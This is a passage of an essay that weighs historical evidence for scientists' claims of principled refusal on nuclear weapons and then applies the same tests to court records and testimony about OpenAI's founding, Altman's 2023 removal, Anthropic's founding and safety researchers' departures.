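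His later career supports his claim that he acted on principle. He gave up his old line of research for the medical uses of nuclear physics, spent the rest of his academic career in a medical college and hospital, and helped organize a travelling exhibition on the good and bad sides of nuclear energy. He also admitted in 1985 that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if the same situation arose again.

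Rotblat's story is probably true in outline, though incomplete. The disappearance of the German threat seems to have mattered more to him than to most of his colleagues, and his wish to get back to Europe may have made it easier to leave. He gave up less than people sometimes suppose, since he could return to physics in Liverpool, but he did leave one of the most exciting laboratories in the world when nobody else would.

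### Pyotr Kapitsa and the conductor's baton

The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa suffered much more than Rotblat. In 1946 Stalin dismissed him as director of his institute in Moscow, and for years he had to work in a small laboratory at his country house. After Stalin's death, JTA's *Dr Kapitsa Famed Jewish Scientist Reported Now Free in Russia* repeated an explanation from The New York Times that Kapitsa had reportedly refused to work on nuclear weapons and insisted that as a scientist he must judge the direction of his own research.

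In 1989 Kapitsa's former assistant Pavel Rubinin published 155 of Kapitsa's letters, most of them to Soviet leaders. The letters suggest a different explanation. After Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. Kapitsa was one of two scientists on the committee that ran it. On 3 October 1945 he wrote to Stalin to complain about Beria.

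Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, traces Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria to the oxygen industry. Kapitsa had invented a new way to make liquid oxygen and ran the government department in charge of producing it. Beria wanted to appoint one of Kapitsa's rivals as the department's deputy head. In his letter to Stalin, Kapitsa recalled that a patriarch had once stood beside the emperor. He said that scientists would sooner or later need that rank, and that it was time for men like Beria to learn to respect them. Since nobody could yet be a patriarch, he wrote, he would rather be a monk, and he asked Stalin to release him from his duties, including work on the bomb.

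Stalin didn't answer. On 25 November Kapitsa wrote again, this time about the bomb alone. He wanted a two-year plan, a single approach, and one commander advised by a small council. He thought the project should look for a quicker and cheaper route than the American one, and that a scientist should have to sign administrators' orders. He wrote that Beria had the conductor's baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa felt responsible for everything "and yet I have no power to do things my way", so he asked again to leave.

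David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, concluded in The New York Review of Books that Kapitsa's letters don't support the idea that he took a moral stand. In Holloway's view, Kapitsa had no objection to a Soviet bomb and disliked only Beria's heavy-handed management and the policy of copying the United States. Kozhevnikov suspects the threats to resign were rhetoric and that Kapitsa was really asking for more power over the project.

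A defender could reply that Kapitsa could hardly raise a moral objection in a letter to Stalin. He was also used to presenting moral aims as practical ones. When the secret police arrested his colleague Lev Landau in 1938, he wrote to Stalin that losing Landau would be a serious blow to Soviet science, without saying that the purges were unjust. A year later he told the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he needed Landau to explain his own discoveries about liquid helium, and the police let Landau go. Kapitsa could have done the same in 1945, using bad management as an excuse to get out of work he thought was wrong.

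In that case, though, he gave Stalin a surprising amount of advice on how to build the bomb faster. His later conduct doesn't fit a moral refusal very well either. While in disgrace, he tried to interest the leadership in the military uses of his new research, and worked on directed-energy beams to defend against aircraft and missiles. These would at least have been defensive, and he badly needed to get back into favour. His son, who might have been glad to credit him with a moral refusal, told PBS only that his father had got into trouble with Beria and lost his posts.

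Beria himself helped start the story of Kapitsa's refusal. Holloway reports that Stalin showed Beria Kapitsa's letter, and that Beria then spread the rumour that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and didn't want to work on the bomb. People in the West who heard the rumour thought it reflected well on Kapitsa.

The dates also count against the story. Stalin let Kapitsa leave the bomb committee in December 1945 and kept him in charge of his institute and the oxygen department. Kapitsa didn't lose those posts until August 1946, after a commission, probably arranged by Beria, condemned his oxygen process. Beria had asked for permission to arrest him, but Stalin refused.

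Kapitsa's claim of restraint was therefore false, although he did sacrifice a great deal. He had probably hoped to gain power rather than lose it. He stood up to one of the most dangerous men in the Soviet Union on principle, but the principle was that scientists should have authority over scientific work. His losses show that he cared strongly about something, but the letters are needed to identify this principle as his motive.

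### Lev Landau under surveillance

Landau, a leading theoretical physicist, worked on the bomb that Kapitsa is supposed to have refused to work on. His group at Kapitsa's old institute did calculations for the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. His colleague Isaak Khalatnikov recalled decades later that when Stalin died in March 1953, Landau said he was no longer afraid and would not work on such things any more.

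Landau left very little writing that could be used to check his claim. In Physics World (2002), Kozhevnikov calls Landau's secret police file probably the richest record of his life. Landau started out as a revolutionary socialist. In 1938 he apparently dictated or approved a leaflet calling on people to save socialism from Stalin, and he spent a year in prison, which convinced him that the Soviet state was a fascist dictatorship.

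In December 1957 the KGB sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a summary of what its agents and hidden microphones had picked up about the physicist Lev Landau. The Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) includes an unverified English translation. According to the summary, Landau was determined in 1952 to do as little as possible for the ministry that built nuclear weapons. He said that anyone sensible would stay well away from hands-on nuclear work, but must be very careful about how he refused.

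In January 1953, at the height of Stalin's campaign against Jews, Landau told a friend that if he were not Jewish he would do no secret work, only pure science. The secret work gave him some influence. He called himself "an educated slave". In the spring of 1955 an agent reported that the head of the nuclear ministry had called Landau in and asked him to return to secret projects. Landau had avoided this by agreeing to discuss such matters occasionally, and then told the agent that no discussions would take place.

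Unlike the men at Farm Hall, Landau spoke while he was still doing the work, in a country where he could have gone back to prison for what he said. His 1952 remark easily passes the timing test, and it supports Khalatnikov's memory that Landau kept working out of fear and stopped when the fear eased.

KGB agents had every reason to report disloyalty, and most later readers see principle in what the KGB considered disloyal, so the agents' bias favours Landau. Relying on any one sentence of the KGB's summary would be unwise. But the summary draws on several agents as well as microphones, covers many years, and includes some remarks in which he praised Soviet policy. It also fits what he did in 1955.

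Landau's work before 1953 is harder to square with doing as little as possible. Gennady Gorelik's biography of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, quoted in *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019), describes the calculations for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the *Sloyka*, or layer cake. Landau's group had to calculate by hand how the explosion would develop. They divided the problem into small steps, but tiny errors can grow from one step to the next until they make the result useless. The group found a new method that avoided this. A second group, set up as a check, denied that the problem existed until officials ordered it to adopt the new method. Landau received a Stalin Prize and was named a Hero of Socialist Labour for this work. He had already received an Order of Lenin and a lesser Stalin Prize for the atomic bomb.

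Kiselev's *L. D. Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008), which draws on the bomb project's archives, also found that Landau made important contributions to these calculations and to reactor theory. If Landau had wanted to sabotage the bomb, he could have kept quiet about the instability, since the other group didn't believe in it. He seems to have meant by "as little as possible" that he tried to keep out of the work, but did it properly when he couldn't. The KGB noted that he carried out his assignments in good faith.

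Doing otherwise would have been very dangerous. When one handwritten page of data about the *Sloyka* went missing at the other institute, the ministry's head of security came to question the man responsible for security there, who shot himself two days later.

The KGB suggested that Landau withdrew from secret work for the selfish reason that it kept him from traveling abroad. This is plausible for the later 1950s, but it doesn't explain what he said in 1952, when very few Soviet scientists could hope to travel, whatever they worked on. Landau himself said that secret work was keeping him from pure science, in which he felt he was falling behind, and that an intelligent man who wanted to be happy should avoid tasks set by the state, especially a state based on oppression.

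In the passages the KGB chose to report, Landau never says that nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves. He objected to working for the Soviet government and wanted to return to his own physics. He was really reluctant, and he did refuse once it was safe to. The best evidence that he had been telling his friends the truth comes from the police's efforts to show that he was disloyal. Secret recordings of the German physicists, by contrast, exposed differences between what they said in private and what some of them later claimed.

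### The report against the hydrogen bomb

In the United States, scientists could put their objections in writing. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission met to consider a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and all eight members present advised against the programme in a secret report that the government released only in the 1970s. The report passes the timing test because the members gave their reasons before President Truman had decided. It passes half of the independence test because they did not write for the public, though they were still trying to persuade officials.

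Their reasons were partly technical. The design of the time relied on the heat of an atomic bomb to ignite a mass of heavy hydrogen. It might need a lot of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors could make only by producing less plutonium for atomic bombs. Even so, the committee thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years.

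The moral reasons appear in two annexes. In one, six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that a bomb with no limit to its power might become "a weapon of genocide", and that nobody should ever produce one. In the other, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it.

The committee's members believed that this bomb would probably work and still advised against it, which makes their objections more impressive than anything the German physicists said. Heisenberg could be glad not to build a bomb that he thought was years away. However, the same report called for more work on atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield, so the members were not rejecting nuclear weapons altogether.

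*The atomic bomb* (2026) attributes Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb to his postwar conviction that nuclear weapons could annihilate humanity. Nine days before the committee's report, he had sounded less certain in a private letter to James Conant, a fellow member. He doubted that the bomb would work, or that anyone could get it to a target except by ox cart. He thought it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, and worried mainly that the country would come to rely on it for safety. His objections seem technical and strategic in the letter but moral in the report's annex.

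Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950. A year later Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, which used radiation from an atomic bomb to squeeze the fuel to a high density. *“Different minds” in the H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes Bethe, who considered the discovery largely accidental. Oppenheimer supported the new design. In 1954 he told a hearing that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", so one could argue against wanting the bomb even if one could have it. He said the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

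This seems to cast serious doubt on the claim that Oppenheimer's objection was mainly moral. The new design did nothing to limit the bomb's power, which the annex had called genocidal. If that power had been his main reason for objecting, a better design should have alarmed him more. His own words suggest that technical doubts were a large part of his objection.

But Oppenheimer said this at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance, where his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him. He had good reason to make that opposition sound technical and to show that it had ended. The timing test gives reason to doubt his 1954 statement, much as it does Weizsäcker's in 1945, except that Oppenheimer had a motive to play down his scruples. The situation had also changed by 1951. The president had decided to pursue the bomb, and American troops were fighting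 in Korea. A design that worked for the Americans could presumably work for the Soviets too, and Fermi and Rabi had always hoped for restraint on both sides.

The moral objection of 1949 was probably sincere, and the report is unusually good evidence that its signers held it at the time. For Oppenheimer, at least, the objection was not strong enough to outlast the technical doubts and political opening that had accompanied it. He can fairly be said to have opposed the hydrogen bomb on principle in October 1949, but leaving out the date would be misleading.

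### Wernher von Braun and the spaceship

Wernher von Braun led the design of the V-2, which Germany fired at London and Antwerp from 1944, and later of the rocket that took Americans to the Moon. In articles and interviews in the United States from the 1950s on, he presented himself as a man who had only ever cared about spaceflight and had taken the German Army's money because nobody else would pay for large rockets.

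Good early evidence supports part of von Braun's claim. He joined a club of amateur rocket builders as a student, before he worked for the Army and before Hitler came to power. In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested him and two colleagues after informers reported them for saying, at a private gathering, that they would rather be building a spaceship and that the war would end badly. As with Landau, a hostile police force recorded the attitude at a time when it was dangerous to hold.

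The historian Michael Neufeld, whose biography *Von Braun* appeared in 2007, accepts that von Braun's passion for space was genuine, but not that it was his only motive or that it kept him innocent of wrongdoing. Von Braun joined the Nazi party in 1937 and the SS in 1940, rising to major. He was ambitious and a nationalist, and he helped persuade Hitler of the rocket's value as a weapon. Neufeld links von Braun's arrest to an attempt by Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to take over the rocket programme. Von Braun was soon released because his superiors persuaded the regime that he was indispensable. After the war, the arrest made him look like a victim of the Nazis.

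The most damaging evidence concerns the underground factory where prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp built the V-2. Thousands of them died there, and making the rocket killed more people than its attacks did. Von Braun later blamed the SS for the prisoners' treatment. But Neufeld highlighted an August 1944 letter in which von Braun told a factory manager that he had gone to the Buchenwald concentration camp himself to look for more skilled prisoners.

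Von Braun could not safely have stopped the SS from using prisoners. But nothing in the letter suggests that he was trying to, and he went further than knowing about the prisoners by choosing workers in person. He therefore does badly on the conduct test, even though the police reports support what he said about his dreams. His claim to restraint was odd in any case. The German physicists said they had held back from a bomb because they wanted a reactor, whereas von Braun built the weapon as the way to get a spaceship.

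## What did court records reveal about OpenAI's disputes?

Historians waited 47 years to read the Farm Hall transcripts. AI companies are much younger than that and seldom publish their internal papers, so lawsuits are the closest substitute for an opened archive. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's emails, messages and private notes, a process called discovery. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in recorded sessions called depositions. People wrote many of these documents without expecting a jury to read them.

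Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has probably revealed more than any other. Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in February 2018. He filed his complaint on 5 August 2024, according to a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone.

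The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took three weeks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the case ended before the jurors could weigh its merits. The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI's founders deceived Musk.

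Lawyers choose exhibits to win, so the documents that came out are mostly ones that one side thought would hurt the other. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the judge then excluded three items that a historian would want to see: a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's dismissal, a law firm's findings on the same subject, and a former executive's posts from May 2024 about why he had left. She had good legal reasons. For example, nobody was calling the article's author as a witness, and she didn't want a trial within the trial about the law firm's methods.

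### The promise to stay a nonprofit

OpenAI's founders originally said they would forgo private profit so that a powerful technology would benefit everyone. Judge Gonzalez Rogers set out much of the private record in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 15 January 2026). In 2015 the founders agreed that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people. They also agreed that the organization would not exist for anyone's private gain, and that "safety should be a first-class requirement". This evidence is more credible because it dates from a time when the founders had no broken promise to justify. However, they also had nothing to sell then, so the principle required little sacrifice.

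In 2017 the founders realized that AGI would need more money than donors were likely to give, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. On 20 September Musk wrote that he had had enough. He told the others to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would not keep funding them until they committed themselves, because otherwise he was being "a fool" who paid for them to create a startup. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and advised OpenAI.

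Musk's email looks like a stand on principle, and his lawyers presented it as one. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responded with notes from a call that same month, in which Musk asked how to get from a nonprofit to something that "is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". (A C-corp is an ordinary American company, and a B-corp is one with a stated public purpose.) Musk's lawyers had quoted the words about philanthropy and left out the reference to a corporation. The judge's summary of the facts also includes only the shortened quotation, so even a court's account can repeat one party's omission.

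OpenAI says the talks failed because Musk demanded full control. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that the founders considered giving him a majority of the new company and four seats on a 12-member board, and each of the other founders one seat. Musk told the jury he had expected his majority to shrink quickly. But he was open to a for-profit company the same month he demanded a nonprofit, which suggests that control mattered to him at least as much as structure did.

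Brockman's private notes became the most famous exhibit. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever had concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", and that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers held that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive Musk. At that stage the law required her to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, so she was deciding only that a jury should hear it.

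The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* wrongly reported that Brockman had called the nonprofit mission "a lie". He wrote that a commitment would turn out to have been a lie if they made it and then converted anyway. In the longer text that OpenAI published, he immediately drafted an alternative to tell Musk: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". He appears to have been looking for a statement that would stay true, which people planning to deceive someone don't usually do.

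The longer text does not clear Brockman, though. He goes on to predict a nasty fight if they ever converted to a for-profit. Musk would then say, correctly in Brockman's view, that "we weren't honest with him in the end", because the two men had still hoped for a for-profit that left Musk out. Brockman was predicting a complaint, which is not quite a confession. OpenAI says that Musk and his staff knew all along which structure the two men preferred, and that the two men never accepted Musk's terms for committing. But if Musk had known everything, it is hard to see why Brockman expected his complaint to be correct.

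Private notes also record passing thoughts. That September, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the November entry he wanted Musk out, but he also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert without him. A lawyer can make him look scheming or conscientious by quoting these notes selectively.

The founders kept the nonprofit structure until Musk left, then announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 and moved all the employees and nearly all the intellectual property into it. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion. Personal gain is therefore a serious rival explanation for the change, although OpenAI also needed capital.

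The most disinterested comment in the court records comes from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who had no part in Musk's quarrel. In March 2018, after Altman had shared plans for a commercial venture, Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He couldn't imagine that the donors had funded an open effort so that others could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft invested $1 billion in the venture the next year.

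Musk and Brockman both saw that the nonprofit structure was useful as well as right. In the September call, Musk said they must "not lose moral high ground", and in January 2018 Brockman told him that the moral high ground was OpenAI's "biggest tool". Each man needed something from the other, so even their private statements of principle had an audience, though neither remark shows that the speaker was insincere. The founders probably wanted a nonprofit in 2015, but by late 2017, according to OpenAI's own account, Brockman and Sutskever preferred a company and would settle for a nonprofit if it could raise enough money.

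### Why the board removed Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board still controlled the business. On Friday the 17th, Sutskever and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, removed Altman as chief executive. Employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman had his job back by the following Tuesday, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

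*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) revisits the announcement at the time, which said that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. Many outsiders guessed instead that the directors had seen something dangerous. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which blamed a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety. A third explanation is that the directors wanted power. McCauley testified to hearing that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that followed the trial.

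The earliest detailed record is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three independent directors before the vote. Lawyers questioned him about it on 1 October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* posted online includes 27 of the more than 350 transcript pages. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear".

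Sutskever wrote the memo before anyone had to defend the dismissal in public, so it passes the timing test on that point. It is still a case for the prosecution. He already thought Altman should go, and the directors had asked him for supporting screenshots after hearing his complaints. He had been considering the idea for at least a year, while he waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified to spending about a year gathering evidence. In the deposition he said only that he had been considering removal for that long, and that even "planning" was the wrong word.)

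Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She also told Sutskever that Altman had lost an earlier job, at the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour, which she had heard from a colleague. Sutskever did not check the story with that colleague. Asked why he had not spoken to other people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." So where his account agrees with Murati's, it may not be independent confirmation.

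Murati testified by video. Bensinger and Babu (2026) report her complaint that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Her criticism is more credible because she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, fearing that his removal would destroy the company, and so had no need to justify his dismissal. By the time of the trial she was running her own AI startup and may have had less reason to be kind to him, but her messages to Sutskever date from 2023.

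Bensinger and Babu report that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", but according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, she accused Musk. The first version is more likely, since Sutskever made the same charge against Altman in his memo, citing Murati.

Toner and McCauley had complaints that did not depend on Murati. According to the Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner learned that ChatGPT had been released when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* adds that she later learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review risky models. She testified that Altman's dismissal had "no one single cause"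 (Fortune, 2026). She listed his honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of the board's processes, and the concerns of two senior managers, and McCauley gave a similar list.

The testimony about safety mainly concerned a model called GPT-4 Turbo. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had falsely told her the legal department saw no need for the safety panel to review a new model. Toner testified that the company released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without that review, after Altman had told the directors it needed none. If Murati and Toner are right, this was a serious matter for a company whose stated purpose was safe AI.

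But Sutskever listed the episode in his memo under lying to Murati. When a lawyer asked him in 2025 whether the model had gone through the review, he didn't know. He also admitted that he had never really known whether Altman supported or opposed a review, though he had thought he did from what others told him.

OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to suggest that the directors had less noble motives. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes McCauley's testimony that Altman had misled another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner out. The directors were therefore protecting a colleague's position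 on the board as well as defending a principle. That same weekend they also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever was very unhappy about this and recalled that the others were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

The merger talks fit directors who trusted Anthropic more on safety, but they fit equally well with directors who had just lost a chief executive and badly needed another. A remark that Sutskever attributed to Toner is more telling. When executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, she answered that this could be consistent with its mission. Someone who mainly wanted power over OpenAI would hardly have said so, because there would have been nothing left to control. (Sutskever was recalling her words almost two years later, and he disagreed with her.)

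The cost test gives only weak support for Sutskever's role in removing Altman. He had expected employees not "to feel strongly either way", so he did not knowingly put the company at risk. When he saw that they did care, he signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He had more to lose when he testified in 2025. He stood by the memo's accusations even though he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

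A perceived lack of candour is the best supported explanation for the board's vote to remove Altman. Sutskever complained of it before the vote, the board gave it as the reason on the day, and even the investigation commissioned after Altman's return found a loss of trust. This makes it likely that the directors thought Altman had lied, though it doesn't prove that he had. Safety helps to explain why they cared so much, because they couldn't oversee a risky technology if they didn't believe what the chief executive told them about it. Nothing in the testimony indicates that they acted to stop a particular dangerous system. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, as Fortune (2024) reported. They may have believed this in 2023 too, but they published the argument after the vote, so it doesn't establish their motive.

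### Why the founders of Anthropic left

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until the end of 2020, when he left with his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. People often describe their departure as a walkout over safety.

The earliest public record is OpenAI's announcement of 29 December 2020. It said that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. It did not cite a disagreement over safety as the reason for their departure, but that omission shows very little, because employers and departing executives both usually want a polite notice.

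Amodei gave a fuller account to the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024. He denied having left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because he opposed commercial products. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things, and he thought it more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's. By his own account, safety and trust were hard to separate. He was speaking four years after he left, as the head of a company that had built much of its reputation on caution.

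Sutskever gave the other side's account in his memo against Altman. Under the heading "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", he complained that Altman had taken no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he did not know Amodei's conditions precisely, but his sense was that they "were not fair" and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

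This is a claim about control, and in some ways it is good evidence. Sutskever made it privately in 2023, before Amodei's interview, and his target was Altman, so he had no obvious need to invent anything about Amodei. But he wrote it roughly three years after the departures, and the heading names him as a party to the quarrel. He would have lost much of his own authority if Amodei had taken over all of research, so he was no more neutral on this subject than Bagge was on Heisenberg.

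Wanting control does not rule out a concern for safety, since a researcher who thinks his colleagues are handling a dangerous technology carelessly will naturally want to be in charge of it. Kapitsa also asked for more authority before he asked to leave the Soviet bomb project, but his letters to Stalin show that he wanted to build the bomb better and faster. Whether Amodei's case was different depends on what he planned to do with the authority. Papers from 2020 might show him asking for slower releases or stricter testing, but they might equally show a dispute about credit and rank.

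Their later conduct leaves the question open. They went on to build the same kind of AI, so they can't have objected to building it at all, and Amodei does not say that they did. They gave up senior posts at a leading laboratory but gained a company to run and a share of it, and ambitious people also leave good jobs for those rewards without any special principle. Sutskever said that three years later both Amodeis joined a call with OpenAI's directors about the proposed merger and expressed excitement, though he did not know which side had suggested it. The merger would have given them control of OpenAI and, if they thought its leaders careless, would also have removed the danger that worried them.

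The most likely explanation combines all three motives: Amodei and his colleagues left because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to handle the technology well and could not get the authority to do it their own way. The evidence for distrust comes from Amodei, and the evidence for the struggle over authority comes from Sutskever. Safety is a plausible reason for the distrust, but the evidence for it so far is mostly what Anthropic's founders have said since. Musk's lawsuit did not require an answer to this question, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked about Amodei's demands, Sutskever's lawyer objected that it was a "waste of time".

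## How should AI researchers' resignations and dismissals be judged?

Musk's lawsuit mentioned Anthropic's founders only in passing, and most safety researchers who leave AI companies never appear in court records. Outsiders usually have to judge a departure from a post on X, a sentence or two from the company, and newspaper reports that rely on unnamed colleagues.

The six tests still apply to AI researchers' resignations and dismissals, but some become easier to pass. A researcher in San Francisco can resign without risking prison, usually has other offers, and so loses much less by resigning than Landau would have. Almost everyone who resigns passes the ability test, since they could have carried on. People tend to claim both that a researcher objected on safety grounds and that the company pushed the researcher out for objecting. It helps to judge these claims separately, because either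 can be true without the other.

### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, and both resigned in May 2024, in the week OpenAI released its model GPT-4o.

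Leike explained himself on X a few days later, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI*, Leike's complaint was that the company had become increasingly hostile to safety work and had deprived the team of resources despite its public promise.

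The complaint about compute is the most useful part, because usage logs could disprove it. That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked. They said that the team had never come close to 20 percent and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Some of them may have been Leike's colleagues, and so not independent of him.

The promise was also vague. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and doubled it every year, reaching 800 units by July 2026. If the promise meant a fifth of the original capacity, the team would get 20 units throughout, and its share would shrink from 20 percent to 2.5 percent. If it meant a fifth of whatever OpenAI had at any given time, the team would get 160 units by July 2026. If it meant a total to be used at any point in the four years, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing in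 the first year without breaking the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, which makes the last reading hard to defend.

Other reports from the time make Leike's general complaint more plausible. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o for safety before its launch. OpenAI denied having "cut corners", though a spokesperson quoted by Press Herald (2024) admitted that the launch had been "stressful for our teams".

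Leike gave up a senior post, but within two weeks he had a similar one at Anthropic. This fits his stated reason well, since he went on doing the same kind of research where he expected more support for it. An ambitious researcher without principles might also have moved to a competitor that offered more compute. Messages from 2023 in which he asked for compute and warned of the consequences of not getting it would help show whether he left out of principle or ambition.

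### What the exit papers did to the evidence

Leike spoke out when most people leaving OpenAI did not. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

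Outsiders could learn almost nothing from silence under those terms, because people with and without serious objections would both have signed and said little. Polite farewells were nearly as uninformative. Sutskever wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, but he testified under oath in 2025 that he had spent part of 2023 trying to remove its chief executive for dishonesty.

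Criticism, on the other hand, became more credible because critics stood to lose money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose equity that, by his account, made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He made that decision before he knew that he would keep the equity, which OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel in May.

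Somebody with a minor grievance would have signed and taken the money, so Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he had a serious criticism and wanted to be free to make it. It isn't evidence that the criticism was right, and it doesn't explain why other people left. Fortune (2024) reported that he suspected others shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it, but he said he could not speak for all of them. Laue was less careful and spoke for his whole group when he told his son what "none of us" had wanted.

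The exit agreements also led an employer to make a retrospective claim. On 18 May 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". Four days later, Vox published some of the company's documents. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that held employees' equity, and several passages in them gave OpenAI wide powers to take it back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter plainly telling a departing employee that keeping the equity depended on signing a release.

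Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know, but chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. He may have approved a general power in 2023 without learning that managers were using it to silence people. Kwon's letter is much harder to excuse this way, because it was short and the threat was its main point. Kwon also acknowledged that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so at least some leaders knew of it before journalists did. The managers' emails about the terms would show who chose them. For now, there is good evidence that some leaders knew, but it is only plausible that Altman did.

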